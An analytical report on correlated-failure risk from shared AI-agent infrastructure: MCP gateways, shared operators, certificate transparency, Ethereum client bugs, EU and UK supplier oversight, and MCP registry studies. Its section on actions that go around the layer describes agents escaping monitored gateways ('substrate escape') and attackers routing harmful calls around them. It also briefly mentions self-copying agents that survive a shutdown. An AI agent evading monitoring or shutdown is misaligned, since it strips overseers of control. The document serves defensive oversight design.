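Those values come from expert judgement about industrial equipment, and there is no good reason to expect AI agents to match them. An attacker can deliberately exploit a flaw that almost never causes accidents and use it to take down every copy that shares it. The data for a better estimate are also missing. Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies, tools or data sources.

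### When correlation raises the expected harm

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, so it raises expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. This might happen because the backups are lost too. Harm can also grow more slowly, in which case correlation lowers expected harm.

This example compares ten independent systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, with ten systems that fully share one layer. The layer fails with probability p′, and all ten systems fail when it does. The harm from one system failing alone counts as 1 unit.

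| How harm grows | Expected harm, ten independent systems | Expected harm, one shared layer | The shared layer breaks even if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of failures | 0.1 | 10p′ | as often as one separate system |
| As the square of the number of failures | 0.109 | 100p′ | about nine times less often |
| 1 unit, but only if all ten fail | 10^-20 | p′ | practically never |
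| 1 unit if any of them fails | 0.096 | p′ | nearly ten times more often |

If the ten systems fail independently, the expected square of the number of failures is np(1 − p) + (np)² = 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109. If they share a layer, all ten fail together with probability p′ and otherwise none do, so the expected square is 10² × p′ = 100p′. The two are equal when p′ = 0.00109.

If harm is proportional to the number of systems down at once, any improvement in reliability is enough to justify the shared layer. If harm grows as the square of that number, the layer has to be about nine times as reliable as the systems it replaces. That factor rises to about 50 for 100 systems and about 91 for 1,000. It never exceeds 100, because with very many independent systems about 1% are down every day, and the squared harm from those is already large.

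Partial sharing matters too. With ten systems and a common cause behind a tenth of the failures (β = 0.1), the expected squared harm is about 0.197, nearly double the 0.109 for independent systems.

In many everyday uses of AI, the harm from a shared failure is roughly proportional to the number of deployments that fail. If the refund agents at ten furniture shops stop for a day, the delay to customers is about ten times as bad as it would be at one shop. It may be slightly less bad than that, since the operator has only one fault to repair. The same is true of agents that draft letters or summarise meetings. For these uses, a competent shared operator is probably a good choice.

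Correlated failures do more harm when organizations serve as backups for each other. Suppose ten hospitals in a city use agents to assign beds. If the agents fail at one hospital, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if they fail at all ten, ambulances have nowhere else to go. Similarly, a shop whose payment provider is down can often use another, provided that one is still up. Some checks on agents also back each other up. A payment company may catch a bad refund that a shop's gateway missed, but not if both rely on the same monitor and it has stopped.

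Secrets fall under the last row of the table. If ten suppliers' agents each hold a copy of the same unreleased design, a leak from any one of them exposes it. A single well-guarded store is therefore safer, even if it is somewhat more likely to leak than each supplier's own store.

For insurers, harm grows faster than the number of failures because their capital is limited. An insurer that can pay five claims of €100 million may go bankrupt at ten. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but can't easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider. Trout and colleagues found that insurers exclude such risks from policies and cap cover in the tens of millions of dollars. This is good evidence that correlation worries insurers, but it doesn't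 show that harm to society also grows faster than the number of failures, because an insurer's bankruptcy hurts the insurer first.

Financial regulators have begun to treat dependence on a few suppliers as a risk in itself. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the European Union's DORA rules partly address this risk by treating outside technology suppliers as critical infrastructure, and Britain was expected to bring major AI providers under similar rules by the end of 2026.

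Trout and colleagues also give reasons why the joint losses may be smaller than the market shares suggest. Model providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider ready. Developers also replace much of the software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause widespread harm. As of July 2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks that could work on almost all agents, including attacks on weaknesses in MCP, but none had caused a major loss.

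### Harm that nobody can reverse

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and intervention can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, and that the way to lower the shared risk is to limit dependence on any single model in advance. If they are right, a common layer's oversight benefits count for little against irreversible harm, where oversight matters most.

The result depends on the stated assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That is reasonable for an agent that acts faster than anyone can respond, or through a channel that no one is watching, but not for a gateway that holds a payment until a manager approves it. The gateway reviews the action before it happens, so review is a form of prevention for the calls that pass through it. The disagreement is then about how many dangerous actions a gateway can hold in time, and whether it still holds them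 when it fails. A gateway that fails closed blocks every call, which is safe but stops all its customers' work, while one that fails open lets every call through and removes the check for all of them at once.

### Which attacks diversity stops

The usual alternative to a monoculture is to run different software in different places. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell (not Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report), and his colleague Ken Birman studied this for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) describes their conclusions from a workshop with 18 speakers. They divided attacks into three classes, and diversity helps against only one.

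Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how software was installed or set up, such as a tool server left open without a password. A monoculture is the better defence against them, because experts can carefully prepare one configuration for everyone to copy. Suppose 100 firms each set up their own gateway, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake. The chance that at least one firm makes one is about 63%. If they all copy one configuration of the same quality, the chance is 1%, but a mistake would expose all 100.

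Technology attacks exploit flaws that developers left in the software. Geer and colleagues had these attacks in mind, and a monoculture does make them worse.

Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and exploit the access that other machines give it. Diversity makes these attacks easier, because if an office has ten kinds of machine that trust one another, an attacker can start with whichever has the most convenient flaw. An AI agent with access to a firm's other agents could give an attacker the same kind of opening. The workshop's remedy was to give each machine fewer permissions inside the network, which would help whether or not the machines were alike.

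Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. In automated diversity, a tool randomly changes details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An exploit that relies on those details then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Firms keep the advantages of using a single product, and an attacker can no longer count on one exploit working everywhere.

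This is hard to apply to AI agents for two reasons. First, the argument for the monoculture depends on configuration mistakes being the main problem, and the workshop had no data on whether they were. Schneider also notes that attackers would turn to other weaknesses once the configuration mistakes were gone. Second, automated diversity does little to protect much of the software around agents. The workshop found that it didn't work for interpreted languages like Python, and one of the two most popular MCP SDKs is in Python. It also wouldn't stop a web page that tricks an agent into issuing a refund, because that attack works through the meaning of the text and not the layout of the program's memory. Even where the method works, it turns a break-in into a crash, and when a shared gateway crashes, everything that relies on it still fails together.

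The workshop report also discusses moving many servers onto shared machines, which closely parallels a hosted gateway. Putting the servers together lets staff watch them and their traffic more closely. But the software that divides a machine among them is itself a monoculture, and an attacker who takes it over controls all the servers.

### The cost of running many different systems

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier still thought that monocultures were dangerous, but he found three flaws in the analysis he had helped write.

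One objection is that computers with the same software are less alike than potatoes of the same variety, because they have different firewalls, settings, updates and networks. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, which is at most about 1%. In terms of the beta-factor model, a shared flaw doesn't have to take down every copy. This objection is good where firms share code but each runs its own copy. It is much weaker where they share an operator, because they all depend on the same running service, with the same settings and updates.

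Diversity also costs money and requires more expertise. A company that runs two operating systems needs people who understand both, and Schneier thinks one system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert administrators. Rausand and Lundteigen mention a similar concern in industrial safety, where some sectors avoid mixing equipment because the extra complexity leads to maintenance mistakes. For AI agents, the alternative to a common SDK is often a small firm's own code. Attackers can't reuse an exploit for the common SDK against it, but fewer people look for its flaws, and nobody publishes advisories about them. If harm is proportional, a small firm that writes its own code is likely to be worse off.

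Schneier also argues that a little diversity doesn't achieve much. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, which he considers "little better than one". That is too pessimistic for accidental failures. Suppose the ten systems from the table are split evenly between two operators, each of which fails independently on 1% of days. Compared with one such operator running all ten, the expected squared harm falls by about half, from 1 to 0.505, and the chance of losing all ten on a given day falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one operator fails nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.99%, so splitting is worse for anything that a single leak would ruin. Schneier's argument is stronger for deliberate attacks, because attackers can develop two exploits if the reward is large enough.

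The 50% cap in the 2003 report would therefore have helped most with services that are still useful when only half survives. The report's claim that the cap would make monoculture risk "moot" overstates how well it would have worked against determined attackers.

Neither a cap nor a second supplier removes the risk in a shared standard. Schneier accepts that some monoculture is unavoidable, because computers need common protocols to communicate. Schneider calls standards a form of monoculture and warns that randomising the code can't protect against a mistake in an interface's rules. MCP's earlier authorisation rules contained such a mistake.

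## The case for common standards with separate operators

Geer and colleagues wanted computers to share less code but more standards. Firms could apply this to AI agents by agreeing on formats for tool calls, identities and records, while using several different programs and operators to handle them. If an operator is too expensive to duplicate, as may be true of the largest cloud companies, a public supervisor would monitor it instead.

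This position assumes that most of the benefit to overseers comes from common formats, while most correlated failures come from common code and operators. If that is right, firms that share formats but keep their code and operators separate can retain most of the oversight benefit and avoid most correlated failures.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to banks by proposing a standard record for every agent they deploy. The record gives the agent's level of autonomy, where it may operate, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. Autonomy ranges from T0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval inside fixed limits. Any program that meets the specification can produce the record, so banks don't have to buy the same one. An independent assessor can test the record's claims,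 and giving the agent a new model or wider credentials can void them.

The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform, and JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have similar systems. If a shared platform's credential template gives too much access, every agent on the platform has the same fault, and none of their separate records would reveal it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore give the platform its own record, with a ceiling that no agent on it can exceed. One breach would void the records of all the agents that depend on the platform. The scheme is a working draft from September 2026, so it proposes a way to divide the problem but does not show whether it works.

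### Which functions need one operator

The assumption about formats is easier to judge one function at a time:

| Function | What firms must have in common | What can stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | a format for agent IDs, and agreement on who may issue them | the issuers |
| Recording | the names and meanings of the fields | the log stores |
| Monitoring within a firm | nothing, though a common format saves connectors | the monitors |
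| Monitoring across firms | fields, IDs, and someone with access to all the records | the systems that produce the records |
| Interrupting an action | nothing | the gateways |
| Shutting down one firm's agents | nothing | the switches |
| Shutting down all agents | an order that every operator will obey | the switches, if there is time |

Common formats are enough for most of these. Monitoring across firms seems to be an exception, because an investigator looking for one agent that cheats 400 shops needs to combine the shops' records. But the shops can send copies after the event. If the combined database goes down, investigators can't see new cases for a while, but the shops keep trading, whereas the failure of a shared gateway could stop them all. The database still carries a shared risk, because a break-in would expose every shop's records.

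A general shutdown is harder with separate operators, because someone has to reach every agent quickly and each operator is another place where the order can be delayed or ignored. The histories of web certificates and the Ethereum blockchain are relevant to how much this matters.

### Many certificate authorities, one format

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. All certificates follow one format, but many organisations, called certificate authorities, can sign them. Each browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. With few exceptions, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any site.

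In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked some of the certificates, but it didn't tell the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome gave the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its list of the authorities that Google used.

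Having many authorities didn't help here and probably made things worse, because an attacker needs to break into only one. If each of 100 authorities has a 0.1% chance of a serious break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Separate operators limit the damage only if each has power over only its own customers. Agent ID systems could easily have the same flaw. If any identity service could vouch for any company's agents, adding more services would make forgery easier.

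The main response was Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google proposed soon after the break-in. It works like this:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, and the site passes these promises to the browser.
3. The browser rejects the certificate if it doesn't carry promises from enough logs.
4. The owners of sites search the logs for certificates that they didn't ask for.

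A log's operator can add entries but can't quietly remove or change them, because the log regularly publishes a short fingerprint calculated from all its entries. Proving that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n intermediate fingerprints, or only 30 for a billion entries. Outsiders can also use the published fingerprints to check that each version of the log extends the previous one.

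Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to come with promises from logs run by different operators. Under these rules, Chrome would have rejected the false Google certificate, or Google would have had a chance to find it in a public log. The logs can't prevent an authority from signing a false certificate, but they have helped expose some. In 2015, Google used them to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Browsers later stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

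This is good evidence that a common format and public records can make many separate operators accountable. The logs also don't interfere with browsing, since a browser doesn't have to contact one every time it opens a page. However, an agent's refunds aren't public by nature the way certificates are. A shop could publish a fingerprint of its records to prove that it hadn't altered them later, but outsiders couldn't check the records for fraud using only the fingerprint.

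### Several programs, one blockchain

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Its validators deposit ether, the ledger's currency, and vote on which version of the ledger is correct, with votes weighted by deposit. They follow one protocol but can choose among several independently written programs, including Prysm, Lighthouse and Teku. Once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for a version, it becomes final, which means the protocol won't reverse it.

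The effect of a bug therefore depends on the share s of the deposits behind the faulty program:

- If s is below one-third, the other programs still hold more than two-thirds and can finalise the ledger without it.
- If s is between one-third and two-thirds, neither side can reach two-thirds alone. Finality stops until someone repairs the program, although new blocks may continue to appear.
- If s is above two-thirds, a program that merely crashes stops finality, but one that accepts an invalid block can make the invalid version final by itself.

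On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running Prysm ran out of resources at about the same time. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, they had received votes from machines that may have fallen behind the network. Prysm rebuilt an old state of the ledger to check each of these votes, and some machines tried to process the same kind of vote more than 700 times at once. The faulty code had been on test networks for a month without causing trouble.

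Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, or 18.5%, and validators lost roughly 382 ether in rewards. Participation fell to 75%, still above the two-thirds needed for finality. Prysm's developers credit the variety of programs with preventing any noticeable effect on Ethereum's users.

That seems right, but the result also depended on which program had the bug. The developers cite an estimate from 12 December that Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network. The same fault in Lighthouse could have left only 44% of the deposits voting, which would have stopped finality. At 56%, Lighthouse would have been about ten percentage points below the share at which a worse bug could finalise an invalid ledger.

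In an earlier, less encouraging incident, Ethereum twice stopped finalising on 11 and 12 May 2023, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Prysm had only about 33% of the network, but participation fell to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second because Teku had a similar weakness. Both programs used a lot of computing power to check valid but outdated votes, while Lighthouse dropped those votes and kept running. Two teams had written Prysm and Teku separately, yet both programs failed on the same input, as has also happened in experiments with independently written programs.

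Lighthouse's choice wasn't better in every case. Prysm's developers point out that if the network had split into rival versions, dropping the votes would have made the split harder to resolve. The network benefited from having programs that handled the problem differently, which separate authorship alone didn't guarantee.

The Ethereum precedent applies only partly to AI agents. Ethereum counts votes from all its validators, so a majority can keep the ledger running while a minority is down. A furniture shop whose gateway has crashed gets no help from another shop with a working gateway. Even on Ethereum, Prysm's users lost money in December although the ledger as a whole was fine. Diversity among gateways would mainly protect people who can go elsewhere, such as ambulance crews who can drive to another hospital.

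### Stopping everything at once

Both precedents include something close to a general order. After the DigiNotar breach became public, the main browser makers stopped accepting the company's certificates within days, and it was bankrupt within weeks. There were many certificate authorities, but a few browser makers controlled the lists of trusted authorities. Rejecting DigiNotar's certificates also disrupted legitimate sites, including those of the Dutch government, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands so that officials could replace their certificates.

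Ethereum has nobody in that position. Prysm's developers could only tell people to restart their machines with a different setting. The *Post Fusaka issues summary*, a preliminary account of the incident, confirms that this was enough without a new release. The developers announced the remedy at 4:34 UTC. Participation passed 80% at 4:45 and 90% at 6:00, but didn't reach 95% until 7:12, more than two and a half hours after the announcement.

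Those operators had a good reason to hurry, because they were losing money until they acted. Obeying an order to shut down agents would instead cost operators money, so voluntary compliance would probably be slower.

Suppose a regulator orders a shutdown of all AI agents, and each operator has a 95% chance of carrying it out within an hour, independently of the others. With one operator, there is a 95% chance that every agent stops and a 5% chance that none do. With ten operators running equal numbers of agents, the chance that every agent stops falls to 0.95^10, or about 60%, but the chance that none stop is negligible. On average, 95% of the agents stop in both cases.

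A single operator is therefore better if one surviving agent could do most of the damage, as with an agent that copies itself. Ten operators are better if the damage depends on how many agents keep running. Having ten also makes it more likely that someone will question a mistaken order.

A common format for shutdown orders, together with a legal duty to obey within minutes, would narrow the gap. But whoever signs those orders would then be a common controller, even without running any infrastructure. For shutdown, common formats therefore cannot provide the benefits of shared infrastructure without the risk of correlated failure, whatever the architecture. The remaining choice is whether to give one party only the power to issue the orders or control of the machines as well.

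### The pull towards one supplier

A stronger practical objection is that separate operators may not stay separate. Most downloads of MCP's SDKs are already for just two languages. Ethereum's supporters have campaigned for years for the network to run on a mix of programs, yet one program may now run more than half of it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, grew to issue more web certificates than any other by giving them away.

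Siddique (2026) runs into the same difficulty in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation. Siddique wants each MCP tool call to produce evidence, signed using special hardware, that an outsider can check without trusting the operator. Anyone could generate the evidence with open software, but a commercial authority would vouch for it at scale, as with certificates. Siddique admits that such an authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. He also expects a format to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer if that firm governs it in practice. These admissions carry some weight because the article promotes a project based on this model.

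He answers that an open format keeps the commercial layer optional and replaceable. The DigiNotar case partly supports this. Its customers could buy certificates elsewhere, and the web kept working without it. But DigiNotar was a small authority, and the Dutch government still found it awkward to replace. If browsers suddenly rejected an authority with half the world's certificates, millions of sites would need new ones at the same time. A common format makes it easier to leave a supplier, but leaving would still be hard if every customer had to do it at once.

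The pull towards concentration is stronger for models and computing than for protocols. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, identifies specialised chips as the most concentrated layer of the supply chain for generative AI in finance. Next is the cloud market, which has high entry and switching costs. Large technology companies increasingly sell both the models and the infrastructure they run on. Many banks can use generative AI only through an outside model.

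The FSB sees some movement away from dependence on one vendor, because banks can store open-weight models on their own machines. It also warns that a bank with too many suppliers may struggle to manage the complexity, so adding suppliers won't always make a bank safer.

Rules can make it more expensive to rely on the same software as most other operators. When Ethereum fails to finalise for long enough, absent validators pay a penalty that grows quadratically. In principle, this makes a popular program less attractive, because its users are more likely to be absent together. But the May 2023 penalties came to an estimated 28 ether, and even with missed revenue the total cost was less than 0.00015 ether per validator, so it isn't surprising that people kept choosing the program they preferred.

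Pressure from regulators may work better where the customers are few and large. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports such pressure on clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. These firms can at least afford a second cloud company, which a furniture shop usually can't, and handling the shop's refunds doesn't justify the expense.

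### Supervising the operators that remain

If some operators will be shared anyway, supervisors can try to make them fail less often. Under the break-even calculation, whether a shared layer is worth having depends on how often it fails. This kind of supervision is most developed in finance, because banks have relied on outside computing for years.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities used those registers to assess how important each supplier was, which critical functions it supported, and how easily firms could replace it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), suppliers could object before the authorities made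 a final decision.

The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* names most of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, the data-centre company Equinix and consultancies such as Accenture. On the day the list came out, an outage at Cloudflare, a network company that isn't on it, disrupted websites around the world.

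Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that the framework allows financial penalties in some circumstances. These powers are considerable, but the overseer can't run the supplier or break it up. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors were expected when the work began in 2026, fewer than two per supplier. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that geography could also limit regulators' control over cloud companies, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

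No specialist AI developer is on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework but gave no timetable, Business Quarter reports. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account. For now, the supervisors can examine the cloud that runs a model but have no direct DORA oversight of Anthropic or OpenAI.

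Britain's regime began later and covers fewer companies. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover specific companies within the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Major AI providers were expected to come under these rules by the end of 2026, but the Treasury has so far designated only cloud and technology companies.

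British regulators can require tests against disruption scenarios, staged reports during an incident, and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Suppliers must also submit an annual self-assessment, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains. But the oversight covers only the resilience of services that suppliers provide to British financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their own backup plans.

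AI companies could also be designated. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. In July its chair, Meg Hillier, said the time might come to consider specific AI firms. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require financial firms to report operational incidents and their outside suppliers, which should help regulators find further candidates for designation.

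The FSB has no comparable powers. It can't designate a supplier, and its decisions aren't binding. In early 2025 it surveyed financial authorities and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities collected information about AI suppliers, but few seemed to assess how critical the suppliers' services were. The FSB concluded that monitoring was at an early stage. At the time, banks appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions, so an outage might have done little harm, but adoption has grown quickly since.

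The FSB's more recent work asks financial firms to manage the problem. An FSB (2026) press release of 31 August reported that its chair, Andrew Bailey, had written to G20 finance ministers about the risks from frontier AI models and asked for resilience among critical suppliers. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes a draft practice under which firms would manage concentration risk and business continuity when they use outside AI. The FSB didn't intend the practices as an international standard. By mid-October it had published a report with 12 of them, according to Lai's (2026) *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

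Supervision has improved the data on technology failures. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual DORA report, which attributes about a third of these failures to outside suppliers. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, but the DORA registers suggest a way to get them, because each firm keeps its own register and the authorities can combine them.

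There isn't yet good evidence that supervision makes failures rarer or shorter. The European work has been running for less than a year and the British work for less than five months. Large outages are also too rare for one quiet year to prove much. A better test would compare, over several years, how often designated and similar undesignated suppliers fail and how quickly they recover.

In the United States, by contrast, Hsu and colleagues note that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance put generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management. American banks must still control their risks, but their examiners have no shared vocabulary for comparing one bank's agents with another's.

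### Agent standards and legal duties to keep logs

Supervisors would benefit more from having separate operators if those operators kept records in a common format. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that could help. It aims to strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, support community-maintained open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It planned to hold listening sessions on barriers in particular industries from April.

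SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that identity and authorisation were a main focus, including how to limit an agent's permissions and log and audit what it does. That is close to what MCP lacks, since an agent still has no ID that works across companies. But consultations are an early step. NIST would have to settle on a format, and companies would then have to choose to adopt it, because NIST's standards don't by themselves bind private firms.

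Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, which must be at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Nwodo and Garg's complaint that logging systems soon discard their traces would therefore matter legally for these systems.

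The duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Many agents won't be covered even then. An agent that only refunds lamps isn't in a listed use, so the furniture shop would have no duty under Article 12 to log the agent's calls.

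The EU AI Act requires logs for covered systems but doesn't prescribe a single format. One bank could record an agent's ID and the person who delegated authority to it, while another records only times and outputs. Both might satisfy Article 12, but an investigator couldn't use the second bank's logs to find out whether the same agent had dealt with both banks. European technical standards could fix this before December 2027 if they specify common fields.

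## Whether the common layer sees agents' actions and can stop them

Common log fields would let an investigator compare two banks' agents, but only if the logs cover what the agents did. The case for a common layer rests on the assumptions that they do, that the records are true, and that someone will stop an agent when the records show a problem.

Each of these assumptions can fail separately. The furniture shop's agent might issue a refund through the payment company's ordinary website, so the gateway never handles it. The gateway might handle the refund but log only the tool's name, not the amount. Or it might log a refund of €4,500 for a €45 lamp but alert an employee who has no authority to block it.

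### Actions that go around the layer

A gateway can inspect only the traffic routed through it, and some MCP traffic never reaches a network. An application can start a tool server as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security test of MCP servers on the internet, excludes these local servers because outsiders can't reach them, but notes that they may be the majority of MCP deployments. Local servers run with the permissions of whoever started them, so an agent on an employee's laptop may be able to open any file the employee can.

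An agent can also leave the layer partway through a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, calls this "substrate escape". It happens when a customer, a web page or another agent suggests continuing on a different service, and the agent moves to one that its deployer doesn't monitor. The framework's remedy is to list the permitted services and treat any other address as text, not a destination. That suits an agent that only issues refunds, but it is much less practical for a research agent, which has to visit pages that nobody could have listed in advance.

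High coverage can be misleading. Suppose 95% of a company's tool calls pass through its gateway. If agents make mistakes at random, about 95% of the mistakes will pass through it too, but an attacker who is steering an agent and can choose the route may send every harmful call around it. Four studies from 2026 measured the applications, the registry and the servers around MCP, but none measured what share of agents' actions passes through a gateway.

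### What MCP applications record and block

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that call MCP tools. They searched GitHub, dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to classify the rest. On 50 applications they also classified by hand, 98.3% of the model's labels were correct, excluding cases it marked as unsure.

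| What the application does | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least part of its MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance | 77.2% |
| Holds a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Logs, but neither restricts tools nor asks for approval | 16.4% |
| None of these | 3.5% |

An application counted towards the logging figure if it logged its connections or its errors, so it could count without recording details such as refund amounts. In 62.8% of the applications, the model can run any enabled tool just by requesting it. This matters more as agents make greater use of tools that change things outside the model rather than just reading them. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis by Stein of 177,436 MCP tools, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

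This doesn't prove that companies run agents without approval steps. The study covered code, not live systems, commercial products may differ, and a company can put a gateway with an approval rule in front of an application that has none. If anything, the variety among applications strengthens the case for a gateway.

An auditor would first have trouble finding out which tool servers an application depends on. A scanner can find a JavaScript project's libraries listed in package.json, but MCP has no standard configuration file. About 85% of the applications keep their list of servers in a file, but the most common name, mcp.json, accounts for only 30.7% of those. Others use a database, and a few have the server's address written into the program or take it from the command line, which leaves no lasting record. An auditor should therefore compare any list the company supplies with the traffic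 leaving its machines.

An auditor with a list would want to look up known weaknesses, but Majeed and colleagues point out that no vulnerability database exists for MCP servers. General databases hold some reports, and Padilla filed 68 weaknesses as advisories on GitHub, but 49 of them were still confidential when the paper appeared. A server may also have no known weaknesses because nobody has tested it.

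Nearly a fifth of the applications (18.9%) use their own code instead of an official SDK to communicate with servers, so an auditor can't assume that they fill in MCP's headers and trace fields as the SDKs do.

### Servers that change after the audit

Even a complete list of servers gives only their names, and what is behind a name can change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the one before.

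Just over half of these servers (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or network address. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the description or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. And 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't notify applications that installed the server before the move.

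Many of the "silent" changes were harmless edits. Rewritten descriptions were by far the most common kind of change. Kraishan thinks most of the moves to another host were routine, but nobody can tell a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry.

The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, which are the names, descriptions and arguments that the model reads when it decides what to call. Suppose the author of the shop's refund tool changes the amount's unit from cents to euros. A call for 4500 would then refund €4,500 instead of €45, but the registry entry could still be identical to the one the auditor approved.

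Kraishan also ran an automated scanner over the source code of 14,353 servers. Among servers with several versions, those with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. A silent change is therefore a low-effort hint about where to look first, but little more than that, because only 56% of the 294 findings Kraishan checked by hand were real. A server's popularity on GitHub was a poor guide to its safety.

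An audit of a registry goes out of date as the entries change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. About three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed, and the 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total. Within 30 days, about 11.9% of the entries in a typical group had changed in some way, but only 3.3% had a new description.

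It is easy to overestimate this rate. On a median day, 1.465% of the entries changed. If every change affected a different server, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

The true figure is a third of that because the same servers keep changing.

Kraishan and Bharti used different denominators to measure how many servers change, so their results seem further apart than they are. Kraishan found that half of the servers with several versions changed. That is about 21% of the whole registry, not far from Bharti's 25%, although the two studies covered different periods and didn't count exactly the same changes.

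Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most often works badly, even though a few servers make most of the changes. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. It would also have missed every server new to the registry, and these made up about half of the servers whose descriptions changed. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of the text the auditor approved, rechecking a server whenever its text no longer matches the fingerprint, and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. Checking 19,000 servers weekly means about 2,700 checks a day.

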